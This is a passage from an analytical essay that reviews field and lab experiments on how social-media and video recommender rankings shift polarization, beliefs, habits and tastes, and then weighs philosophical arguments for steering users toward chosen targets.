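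According to the abstract, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These averages include people who rarely used a given platform, and average use was only about six minutes a day on Facebook, two on Reddit and three on X. The supplement gives nearly identical figures for the two reordering rankers alone, whereas a simple average of the five rankers would put the increase on X at about 0.13 minutes. The abstract's figures may therefore describe only those two rankers.

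Either way, the results count against the assumption that a less divisive feed must reduce use of a platform, though they don't rule out a reduction. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that use fell on two of the three platforms, despite the paper's subtitle. He speculates that participants stayed longer on X because it had become so infuriating that the altered feed was a relief. The researchers say they don't know why X differed.

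### Turning hostility up and down

An earlier experiment on X used the same kind of browser extension but targeted only hostile political posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had a language model check political posts for eight signs of hostility, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

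The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. For the first three days, they used X as usual. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. The researchers compared each group with its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
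| Warmth toward the other party, afterwards | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The opposite effects of adding and removing hostile posts are good evidence that the posts themselves affect people's feelings. They also show that whoever controls the feed could use the same method to make people more hostile. Adding about a quarter more hostile posts seems to have had as large an effect as removing nearly all of them, but the intervals are too wide for a firm comparison. The differences in anger did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

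Stray and colleagues treat the 2.1 degrees as similar to their own 1.5, but the measures differ. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other. If about half of that change came from people cooling toward their own party, the comparable figure is roughly 0.7 degrees. The narrower experiment would then have had perhaps three times the effect, which makes sense if hostile posts cause most of the harm. It also measured the effect after one week rather than several months.

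Effects were even larger in the laboratory. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) had people read a fixed feed for about five minutes. Those whose feed had hostile posts moved down scored 69 on a measure of partisan animosity, compared with 75 for those whose feed was ranked by engagement. One would expect a smaller effect in a field experiment, because participants see other things all day.

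Accounts differ on whether showing people fewer hostile posts on X reduced their engagement. The 2024 text reports no significant change in time spent or likes, though people liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Both accounts are compatible with a small drop in engagement.

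### Switching the algorithm on and off

The first large experiments on feed ranking and political attitudes took place around the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. In related experiments, they removed reshared posts, reduced content from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. None of these changes detectably affected polarization, even though the chronological feed greatly changed the political content people saw and led them to use the platforms less.

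One explanation is that feeds have little effect on people's politics. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team favours another, that Meta's academic partners tested the wrong changes. A chronological feed removes the engagement ranker but doesn't select for constructive posts, and showing users more posts from the other side may also show them more of its insults.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a third explanation. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effects of starting to use the algorithm as well as stopping. The Meta experiment had tested only stopping.

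Starting to use it moved people's opinions to the right. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed:

| Opinion or behaviour | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

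On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to, which would also explain why the Meta experiment found no effect.

The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11%. This doesn't show that anyone at X had chosen to steer users toward conservative opinion. The algorithm also strongly favoured posts with many likes and comments, and earlier research found that it already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company.

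The evidence for the asymmetry is limited. It rests on only about 1,200 people who had actively chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways that adjusting for age, education and similar traits can't remove. The opinion shifts also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

Affective polarization did not change in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are more rigid than opinions on current events, which may be right. But Piccardi and colleagues shifted those feelings in a week by changing hostile posts specifically, so the effect probably depends as much on what a ranker changes in the feed as on how rigid the attitude is.

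### Beliefs about other people and about facts

Feeds can also affect what people think others believe. William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, whose open design let them build the feeds themselves (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the reach of toxic posts and extremely frequent posters and favoured constructive posts.

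After the election, the engagement-based feed contained up to about 80% more moral outrage than the chronological feed. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and were less accurate in judging how acceptable others found toxic posts. According to a summary of the study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, perceived dislike of the other party rose by about 4.5 points. The diversified feed helped people judge norms more accurately but didn't significantly change animosity. The researchers also didn't detect a change in how extreme people's own positions on issues were.

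Over two months, the feeds changed people's perceptions of others more clearly than their own views. A designer could aim to make those perceptions accurate. This seems less intrusive than choosing how warmly people should feel about a party, since designers can use a survey to find out what others think is acceptable. After the election, users of the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. However, Bluesky's users lean left and might respond differently from people elsewhere.

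Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, studied beliefs in a controlled online experiment rather than on a live platform. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Then 1,000 others stated their beliefs on those topics before and after seeing feeds of three posts. The researchers used the first group's votes to build several kinds of feed and compared them with a random one.

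Participants whose feeds showed posts that their own political side approved of ended up with the most polarized and least accurate beliefs. Feeds of posts that both sides approved of increased agreement in some cases, and feeds that the researchers designed to increase collective accuracy improved factual judgments. Yet participants rated the posts approved by their own side as more insightful. A service that used such ratings to identify informative posts would therefore favour the feed that led to the least accurate beliefs.

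The experiment shows that choosing which existing posts people see can change what they say they believe. It provides little evidence of how much a real feed would change stated beliefs because, very unlike in ordinary use, participants saw three posts and were immediately asked a question.

### What 1.5 degrees amounts to

If the Prosocial Ranking Challenge affected a woman by the average amount, and she had given her own party 70 degrees and the other party 30, she would now give them about 69 and 31. She would be very unlikely to notice the change, and her ratings could easily vary by more than that if she answered the same questions twice. If we picked one person at random from the altered feeds and one from the control group, the first would be less polarized about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming that scores on the index follow a bell curve.

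But she may not have been affected by the average amount. The same 1.5 degrees could come from everyone shifting by 1.5 or from one person in twenty shifting by 30 while the rest didn't change. The difference matters a great deal for autonomy, because someone whose feelings about half the country moved by 30 degrees would have much more reason to ask what had happened to her feed.

A small average change can still matter in a large population. If thermometer gaps follow a bell curve with the average and spread found in the experiment, and everyone's gap shrinks by 1.5 degrees, the share of people with a gap of more than 75 degrees would fall from 16.2% to 15.2%. That is about a million people on a platform with 100 million users. Their lives and politics might not change noticeably, though, since somebody who moves from 76 degrees to 74.5 is still very hostile.

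Stray and colleagues prefer to compare the effect with the growth of the gap in the United States, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades. At that rate, 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of growth. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison makes the effect sound bigger than it is, since 1.5 degrees is only about 6% of the 24 degrees added over forty years. In a meta-analysis they cite, one-off interventions, such as a short conversation or a quiz, reduced the gap by 5.4 degrees on average. Those effects tend to fade, whereas a platform can apply a ranker to everybody and leave it running.

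### How much of a person's feed changed

The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. To qualify, participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. The extension recorded an average of about eight and a half active minutes a day across the three platforms, but about half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so most of what they saw was probably unaltered. A platform that also changed its phone app might have a larger effect, as the team expects, but nobody knows whether the effect would grow in proportion.

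The treatment also lasted less than the stated six months. The researchers collected data from September 2024 to February 2025, but the reordering rankers started in early September, the other three started in October, and the last survey ended on 20 January. By then, people had used their altered feeds for three to four and a half months. The pre-election survey came only one or two weeks after three of the rankers had started on Facebook.

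Many people dropped out. More than 250,000 started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for a week and completed the first survey. Everyone saw an unaltered feed for at least the first two weeks, so the rankers can't have caused these early departures. The final survey had 3,739 respondents, far fewer than planned. The comparison between groups still looks sound, because similar shares of each group answered the later surveys and the researchers found no sign that the kinds of people who left differed between the altered-feed groups and the control group. The main problem is that those who remained may not resemble other users, since they were willing to let strangers alter their feeds for a few dollars, and 62% were Democrats or leaned that way.

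The attitudes are also self-reported. People may give answers they think researchers want, although this is less likely when they don't know what has changed. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. Even a sincere thermometer rating doesn't show how someone would treat a neighbour who votes the other way. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team recorded 1.2 million posts and comments by participants but has not yet analysed their text. That analysis may show whether people also wrote differently.

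### One changed feed among millions

In all the field experiments, a small number of people saw altered feeds while everyone else on the platform carried on as before. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, people would also respond to changes in each other's behaviour, and those who earn a living by attracting attention would adapt to the new ranking.

Stray and colleagues expect this to strengthen the effect. Less polarized people share less polarizing material, so their friends would see less of it too. Politicians and journalists might also write differently if they found that outrage no longer reached many people. Both effects seem plausible, and an experiment on scattered individuals would not detect them.

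The effect could also weaken if writers learned to get high scores from the classifier rather than to be fair to opponents. The team had planned to reward "nuance" but dropped that score after finding that it mostly measured comment length. If a platform had used it for everyone, it would have favored people who write long comments. A propagandist could likewise learn to open with a personal story, write in a compassionate, well-reasoned tone, and score highly on several of the remaining qualities.

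Testing these possibilities would require changing the feeds of whole communities and comparing those communities with others. Several members of the team are now building recommenders for Bluesky and related services through a project called GreenEarth, which would let people choose such feeds. That would put the rankers into everyday use, including on phones, but their effects would be harder to measure because people who choose a bridging feed probably differ from those who don't.

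## What lasts after the steering ends

Suppose the video service moves slaughterhouse documentaries up the cooking viewer's feed for a month, and she watches two a week. When the service stops promoting them, she may go straight back to lamb recipes. She may have come to care how farms treat animals, and search for such films herself. Or she may never think of searching, but keep watching two a week because the recommender has recorded that she watches them and now ranks them highly for her.

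A "long-run effect" of steering could be an effect that holds for as long as the steering continues, a change in the person that outlasts it, or a change in the recommender itself. The first is enough for a designer who only wants less hostility on a platform and can leave the ranker running. The months-long polarization trial measured this kind of effect, since people answered the surveys while their feeds were still altered. A change in the person matters more for autonomy, because it stays with her when she closes the app. But if she still watches two documentaries a week after the steering ends, the service can't tell from its logs whether she has changed or the recommender has. To find out, someone would have to ask her, look at what she searches for, or give her a feed that ignores the data from the steered month.

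### A campaign to send people to bed

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. The campaign was also a randomised experiment, which Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

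The platform put a random 10% of its users in the treatment group. From 29 April to 6 May, whenever one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker added a fixed bonus to the score of every reminder clip, making a reminder more likely to appear. The bonus ended permanently once a user had received one reminder, so each person got at most one boosted video in a feed of about 400 a day. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each group. A reminder reached 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group.

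During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. For a typical user, who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, the overall increase is a little over two minutes a day.

Most of the treatment group never received a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that the reminders raised their night use by 93%. That percentage is probably too high, because it compares the increase with average night use across all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night that week. People who received a reminder were already using the app at night, so they started from a higher level.

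The researchers followed both groups for eight more weeks. Their weekly analysis gives slightly different figures for the campaign itself:

| Week | Total use | Use from 1 to 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +2.07% | +13.82% |
| 1 | +0.86% | +6.93% |
| 2 | +0.80% | +6.14% |
| 4 | +0.94% | +4.95% |
| 6 | +0.85% | +4.80% |
| 8 | no clear effect | +3.60% |

The evidence for a lasting rise is strong for night use but much weaker for total use, where the effect in several weeks is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

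One group may have behaved as the platform hoped. Among people who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, the treatment group spent about 2% less time on it at night than the control group. This result is also significant only at the 10% level, so it may be due to chance.

### What the recommender may have learned

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence that its estimate was wrong. The campaign broke this cycle because people enjoyed seeing the celebrities, even though they ignored the advice, and the system then showed them more similar videos.

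The researchers' formal model also explains why ordinary use wouldn't have corrected the mistake. Suppose m is the system's estimate of the share of celebrity videos a user would like in her feed, and s is the share that her latest behaviour suggests. The system combines them:

```
new estimate = (1 − ω) m + ω s
```

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the new behaviour is more informative. Because updates use resources, the platform changes the feed only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold.

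Suppose a hypothetical user would be happiest with 10% celebrity videos, but the system's estimate is 2% and the threshold for changing her feed is two percentage points. In an ordinary week she sees few celebrities, so ω might be 0.1. The estimate then rises to 2.8%, too small a change to affect her feed. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate rises to 6% instead, and her feed changes and stays changed after the bonus ends. It is fair to doubt whether one short clip could supply so much evidence.

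Over the next eight weeks, the mix of videos recommended to the treatment group differed from the control group's in most of 38 content categories. Celebrity videos gained surprisingly little, making up 2.03% of the control group's recommendations and about 2.04% of the treatment group's. Games gained much more, with 3.92% in the control group and about 4.07% in the treatment group. Anime and astrology also had larger proportional gains than celebrities, while news, cars and farming made up a smaller share of the treatment group's recommendations than of the control group's.

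Luo and colleagues reply that the system had learned about a broader taste for entertainment. Before the experiment, they measured how often each category appeared in the feeds of people who watched a lot of celebrity content. Categories that appeared more often tended to gain more from the campaign, a relationship very unlikely to be due to chance. Still, if the campaign revealed an unmet taste for celebrity content, the system responded mostly by recommending other categories.

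The results rule out simple novelty fairly well. If people had just been amused to see a film star tell them to go to bed, the effect should have ended soon after the clips did, but the researchers still found more games in people's feeds two months later.

Advertising is harder to rule out as an explanation. The clips may have reminded people how much they liked celebrities and related entertainment, which should have made them more likely to play such videos when the feed offered them. Luo and colleagues found that people played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, but the increase wasn't reliably larger in categories close to celebrity content. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranker doesn't control, didn't change. That counts somewhat against the idea that the campaign made people fonder of the app in general.

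A further test is less convincing than the paper suggests. The theory predicts the largest changes among people who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system's estimates of their tastes should be the least certain. The researchers divided users into five groups by earlier exposure, and the share of celebrity videos rose most in the second and third groups, by 1.1% and 1.7%. But none of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

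A habit of staying up late remains a serious alternative explanation for the lasting effect. Someone who goes to bed later for a week may well continue. Luo and colleagues reject habit because it should repeat people's old viewing patterns, whereas the campaign changed the mix of videos. But the ranker takes the time of day into account. If feeds at 2 a.m. contain more games and less farming than feeds at noon, staying up late would change the mix even if the system had learned nothing new about anyone's tastes. Staying up late would also explain why the lasting effect is concentrated at night, whereas a feed that suited people better should have kept them watching at lunchtime too.

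The platform could test whether the lasting change is in users' habits or in the recommender by leaving the campaign week's data out of the recommender's training for a random half of the treatment group. The change would be in their habits if that half also stayed up late for weeks, and in the recommender if only the other half did.

Whichever explanation is right, the designers got nearly the opposite of the result they chose. A service that promotes slaughterhouse documentaries for a month could have the same problem. If the cooking viewer clicks on them, the ranker might predict that she likes shocking videos and go on to fill her feed with car crashes.

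### Tastes after the recommendations stop

Studies of music have asked people directly about their tastes. For *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music. For four weeks the participants listened to music as usual. For the next four, they heard a three-minute mix of electronic music every weekday. Half heard a different electronic genre each day, and the other half heard only trance. The researchers surveyed them a final time four weeks after the mixes ended.

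The main question was how often participants would be open to an hour of electronic music, on a scale from 0 (not even once a month) to 5 (every day). Right after the four weeks of mixes, scores were slightly higher than at the start (p = 0.05). A month later, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.16). Porcaro and colleagues infer that openness fades rapidly once the recommendations stop, which may be true, but their data are too weak to establish it. The initial rise was barely detectable, and the median score was 4 out of 5 at every stage, so many participants had little room to become more open.

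Participants remembered a larger change than the scores show. In the final survey, which used a different five-point scale, they rated their openness before the study at 2.94 and their current openness at 3.48. Anyone who asks users whether a recommender has changed them will probably find a similar discrepancy.

One change did last among listeners who heard all the genres. At the start, 79% of them disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. After the mixes, only about half disagreed, and the figure was about the same a month later. The trance group's answers hardly changed. So listeners seem to have kept what they learned about the music, though it's unclear whether they came to want more of it. The cooking viewer might likewise remember how abattoirs work long after she stops watching films about them.

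*Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022) describes a six-week study that tracked what Spotify users played as well as what they reported. Users chose a genre they wanted to know better from a list that put the genres furthest from their tastes at the top. A random half began with a playlist of songs typical of the genre, while the rest began with songs from the genre that resembled what they already liked. In three later sessions, users set the balance between the two kinds of songs with a slider. Of the 338 people who completed at least two sessions, 251 completed all four.

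The first playlist changed people's next slider setting by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its influence on the slider then faded. Yet by the last session, people's most-played tracks had moved slightly closer to the genre they had chosen, and this shift was larger among people who began with typical songs.

The average movement is hard to interpret, because everyone used the tool and the researchers had asked them to listen to its playlists. The difference between the two random halves is better evidence that one playlist can have an effect several weeks later. But that effect could come from Spotify's recommender, which may have responded to the playlist by suggesting similar songs. Porcaro and colleagues put their optional playlists on YouTube so that participants' Spotify recommendations wouldn't change.

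Spotify itself ran a much larger trial in April and May 2019 to get music listeners to try podcasts (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*). The trial covered 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All saw a row of suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For a random group, the row showed ten podcasts that a model chose based on their music history. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

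Over two weeks, the personalised suggestions led to 28.9% more podcast plays per user. The increase came from more people trying a podcast at all. In a follow-up that ran to July, the effects shrank quickly or disappeared.

Both groups had received podcast suggestions, so the follow-up can show only that one kind of suggestion lost its advantage over the other. The people who tried a podcast in April may have soon stopped, or the other group may have caught up. Spotify would have needed a third group that saw no podcast suggestions to find out whether two weeks of promotion created a habit.

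### Habits and opinions

Habits may last better when people practise them deliberately. In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), researchers reminded some Facebook users what they had come to the site to do, and removed the news feed for others. After the reminders stopped, the users who had received them visited a median of 9.8 times a day, compared with 29.4 before the study. Some said in interviews that they had got used to asking themselves why they were opening Facebook. The users who had lost their news feed reported less passive scrolling once it came back.

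These changes are large, but they come from comparing the same people before and after, so other events in their lives could have contributed. The interventions also differ from steering toward chosen content, because the reminders referred to the users' own goals and gave them something to do that didn't depend on Facebook's ranker. A viewer who learns to check where her meat comes from could keep doing so without the video service, but if she has only learned to click on documentaries, she depends on being offered them.

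*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a follow-up for political opinions. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and recommended that some of them follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Their own algorithm, in effect a small recommender with a political aim, matched each person with creators who suited their interests, from a pool with progressive views. Some participants could also earn $20 in each of nine fortnightly quizzes about the creators' non-political videos.

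People offered the quizzes watched 11 to 15 videos per creator from August to December 2024. Shortly before the election, their policy views were about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of those of a comparison group whom the researchers had paid to follow non-political creators. Part of that gap arose because the comparison group had moved right. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the quizzes led these mostly liberal participants to spend more time on social media while right-leaning content was doing well there.

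By January 2025, after the payments had ended, the differences in opinion had shrunk, but people who had followed progressive creators were still about ten percentage points more likely to favour liberal over conservative causes when donating. The election had also passed by then, so it is hard to say how much of the shrinkage came from ending the payments.

People also kept watching the creators in the month after the payments stopped. They may have grown to like the creators, but they had also followed the accounts, so the platforms would have kept showing them new videos unless they unfollowed. Gauthier and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why turning off X's algorithm didn't reverse its effects.

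Chmel and colleagues cite earlier research on news exposure that had mixed results. Students in China whom researchers encouraged to read uncensored foreign news kept reading it, but Fox News viewers whom researchers paid to watch CNN mostly went back to Fox. One possible reason is that the students had found something they couldn't get before, while the Fox viewers had always been able to watch CNN. Most users of a large platform are more like the Fox viewers, since the promoted content was already available to them.

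There is even less evidence about whether recommenders can make people eat more healthily in the long term. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, catalogued 87 ways of nudging people and found that researchers had tried only a small fraction of them in recommenders. They imagine a recipe service that keeps suggesting the unhealthy dishes a user likes but highlights healthier ones beside them. Porcaro and colleagues mention a real app whose recommendations improved people's diets. A useful follow-up would look at what users cook a few months after the highlighting or the app is gone.

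### Years and values

None of these follow-ups lasted much longer than two months after the steering ended. People acquire many of their tastes and convictions over years, and a recommender may influence them for just as long. A small effect could add up over that time, or people could get used to the steering and stop responding. Two months of data aren't enough to tell which happens.

Theory doesn't fill the gap, because modellers have to assume how much lasts. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who click less when they notice their opinions drifting. For someone without social influences who ignores the latest recommendation, the model gives:

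```
next opinion = a × original opinion + (1 − a) × present opinion
```

The researchers assume that a is at least one half. If recommendations have moved a user's opinion by 0.4 and she then stops clicking, the difference falls to 0.2 or less at the next step, then to 0.1 or less, and soon almost vanishes. The simulated users of Bi and colleagues have no original taste to return to, so they stay roughly where the last item left them, and the effects of steering accumulate. The two models differ on whether steering lasts because of the equations the researchers chose.

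The largest omission from these studies is whether users' values changed. The studies measured viewing time, willingness to listen to a kind of music, and opinions about policies and politicians. Values are more general than any of these, and should affect choices that the recommended content didn't cover. If the cooking viewer had come to care about animals, and not just to dislike the abattoir in one film, she might also buy different eggs or refuse to visit a circus. A researcher could ask her and a control group about such choices a year later, but no published trial of a recommender seems to have done so.

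Such a study would be difficult. Participants drop out, and Porcaro and colleagues had usable answers from only 94 of their 110 after twelve weeks. Over a year, the platform would also change its ranker several times, and members of the control group might see the same films elsewhere. A large random sample would deal with much of this if similar people dropped out of each group. The researchers would not need a platform's permission, since Chmel and colleagues recruited and followed participants for five months without working with one.

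## Reasons for choosing a target on users' behalf

Even if the video service could reliably lead its cooking viewers to slaughterhouse documentaries, it would need a reason to do so, since the viewers came for recipes. Its designers might say that every ranking influences people, so they may as well choose a good influence. They might say that clicks are a poor guide to what benefits people, or that viewers give in to videos they don't value. Or they might point to the effects its viewers have on people and animals outside the service.

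### Every ranking influences people

The argument that no ranking is neutral has three premises:

1. A recommender has to put some items above others, and the order affects what people watch.
2. No order is neutral, because any way of choosing one relies on somebody's values.
3. If designers can't avoid influencing people, they may choose the influence that does the most good.

So designers may pick a worthwhile target and rank content with it in mind. Rodriguez and Watkins apply the same reasoning to character in *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (2009). They argue that recommenders already influence people's moral development, so designers should influence it deliberately and well.

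In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) defends the claim that no ordering of results is neutral. He counts a system as neutral only if no values other than its aim affect how it delivers results. A search engine's aim is relevance, so a neutral one would rank pages by relevance alone.

A search for "hurricane" might return two pages. The long one explains how hurricanes form, then describes forest fires and Hurricane Hortense, an unremarkable storm. The short one covers tornadoes and the much better-known Hurricane Katrina. The long page has more information, while the short one covers a more prominent storm and a disaster more like a hurricane. All three qualities bear on relevance, but the concept of relevance doesn't determine how much each should count, so whoever ranks the pages has to use some other value to decide.

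Phillips-Brown holds that a searcher's purpose fixes the weights only in some cases. If a priest and a thief both ask why Willie Sutton robbed banks, the priest wants to know about Sutton's character and the thief about the money. But a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose that precise. Recommenders have even less evidence of a user's purpose, because their users don't type a query.

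This gives designers limited freedom. If two lamb recipes, one filmed in a studio and one on a farm, would serve the cooking viewer equally well, her tastes don't settle which should come first, and the designer can hardly wrong her by preferring the farm. But the ranker in the earlier example gave the documentary 1.2 and a recipe 2.9, and few sensible ways of weighing her interests would reverse that order, so a designer who puts the documentary first is overriding her tastes. Influence paths make this limit hard to enforce, because each video might suit her about as well as the one it replaced while the whole sequence leads her to content she would never otherwise have reached.

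Phillips-Brown calls neutrality a "red herring", neither good nor bad in itself. In June 2006, Google changed its search algorithm, and the price-comparison site Foundem fell from the top three results to somewhere in the 70s. The EU later fined Google €2.42 billion for unfairly favouring its own shopping product. Google couldn't defend itself by pointing out that no ranking is neutral, and neither can a service that promotes documentaries. In both cases, the question is which values shaped the ranking and whether they should have.

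Users can also choose those values themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) starts from the same premise, that feeds are "inherently value-laden", and presents a method that lets users say which values they want their feed to reflect.

### Unavoidable influence and aimed influence

The premise that designers may choose the best influence faces a separate objection, familiar from the debate about nudges. Nudges are changes in how options are presented that alter behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. Critics accept that every supermarket layout affects what people buy but, as *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* reports, deny that this gives anyone a reason to shape purchases intentionally. They argue that a layout doesn't subject shoppers to another person's will if nobody designed it to change their behaviour.

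Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, reply with the case of Carolyn, a cafeteria manager who can accurately predict what customers will choose under every layout, including the one that would result if she did nothing. She knows what she is leading customers to eat whichever layout she picks, so a customer who objects can ask her to steer him differently, but not to stop. Suppose the cafeteria fires her and the remaining staff accidentally produce almost the same layout. Her equally expert successor, James, sees what it will do and leaves it unchanged. Ivanković and Moles think the customer has exactly as much reason to complain about James as about Carolyn.

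They contrast her with Naïve Bill, who has studied behaviour for a week and can predict the effects of only one layout. Bill could avoid that layout, so a customer may fairly object if he uses it.

Recommender designers resemble Carolyn in some respects and Bill in others. A large platform can test two rankings on samples of its users and learn within days how each changes what they watch. It knows far less about how either ranking will change their attitudes or habits. The Chinese platform's bedtime reminders, for instance, kept people up later. So the reply to the critics works much better for a target like "she watches this film" than for "she comes to disapprove of industrial slaughter".

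Ivanković and Moles say that their argument doesn't favour steering people in any particular direction, and shows only that having been left alone doesn't count in a layout's favour. Even Carolyn still needs a reason to promote salad, and the video service needs one to promote documentaries.

Arranging options also differs from pursuing people who decline them. Carolyn has to put the food somewhere, but she doesn't have to follow customers who walk past the salad and offer it again in a more appealing bowl. A service with a steering target does something like this when it responds to a skipped documentary by planning another route to its target. Ivanković and Moles could answer that giving up also has predictable effects. That is true, but it doesn't address a viewer who objects to being pursued rather than to being affected at all.

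### Clicks and welfare

Defenders of ordinary ranking might argue that it gives people what they prefer, and that people are better off when they get what they prefer. If so, a designer who ranks a documentary above a recipe that viewers prefer has to explain why she is making them worse off.

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that this defence is "severely undertheorized and defective". It assumes that choices reveal preferences and that satisfying those preferences improves welfare (how well someone's life goes). They find that recommender researchers have no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and instead refer loosely to old economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted.

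The link from choice to preference is doubtful, as Brown's example of the twelve-second video showed, and the link from preference to welfare has problems too. Voorhoeve points out that people care which preferences they have and can change their minds about which are good to have. He argues that this undermines preference satisfaction as a measure of welfare. The problem is especially serious for a system that may itself change preferences, because a service could score well on this measure by teaching its users to want whatever it had most of. If a month of butchery videos gives the cooking viewer a taste for butchery, more butchery will satisfy her new preferences but not her old ones, and the measure gives no way to decide which to count.

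If Khosrowi and Beck's criticism succeeds, designers can no longer treat ranking by clicks as a default that needs no defence, but the criticism doesn't justify any other aim. A designer who says that documentaries make viewers better off also needs an account of welfare and evidence that her films promote it. She may have less evidence than designers who follow clicks, since someone who has watched two hundred lamb recipes to the end probably does like them. Khosrowi and Beck propose an interdisciplinary research programme to give recommenders a coherent theory of welfare.

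The preference standard can also be repaired. In *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, Fumagalli defends the view that welfare depends on satisfying the preferences people would have if they were properly informed. One objection he answers is that such theories assume a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would emerge if mistakes were removed. He accepts that serious difficulties remain but argues that philosophers and economists may rely on specific versions of the theory. On such a view, the service should try to find out what a well-informed viewer would want, which might be the documentary, though the designer can't assume so.

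The best reason for deferring to viewers may be that the choice is theirs, whatever its effect on their welfare. We let adults choose their own books for this reason, even when we think they choose badly. Khosrowi and Beck's criticism does not weaken it. But it supports ordinary ranking less than it seems to, because ranking relies on behaviour such as pausing on a video for twelve seconds, which is hardly a decision about what to see next month. A service that wants to respect viewers' decisions should ask them to choose what it recommends.

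### Temptation

A more specific complaint about clicks is that people often choose what they don't value. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) base the recommender in *Recommendation and Temptation* on this complaint. One of them once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

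An experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, described by Brown, provides better evidence that people struggle to do what they want online. Participants could set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. With no incentive to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the last weeks of the experiment. Average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

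In the model, each item has two values for a given user. Enrichment is what she gets from it by her own standards, and temptation is its immediate pull. She also has an outside option, such as another app, a book or sleep. She takes whichever available option has the highest choice score:

```
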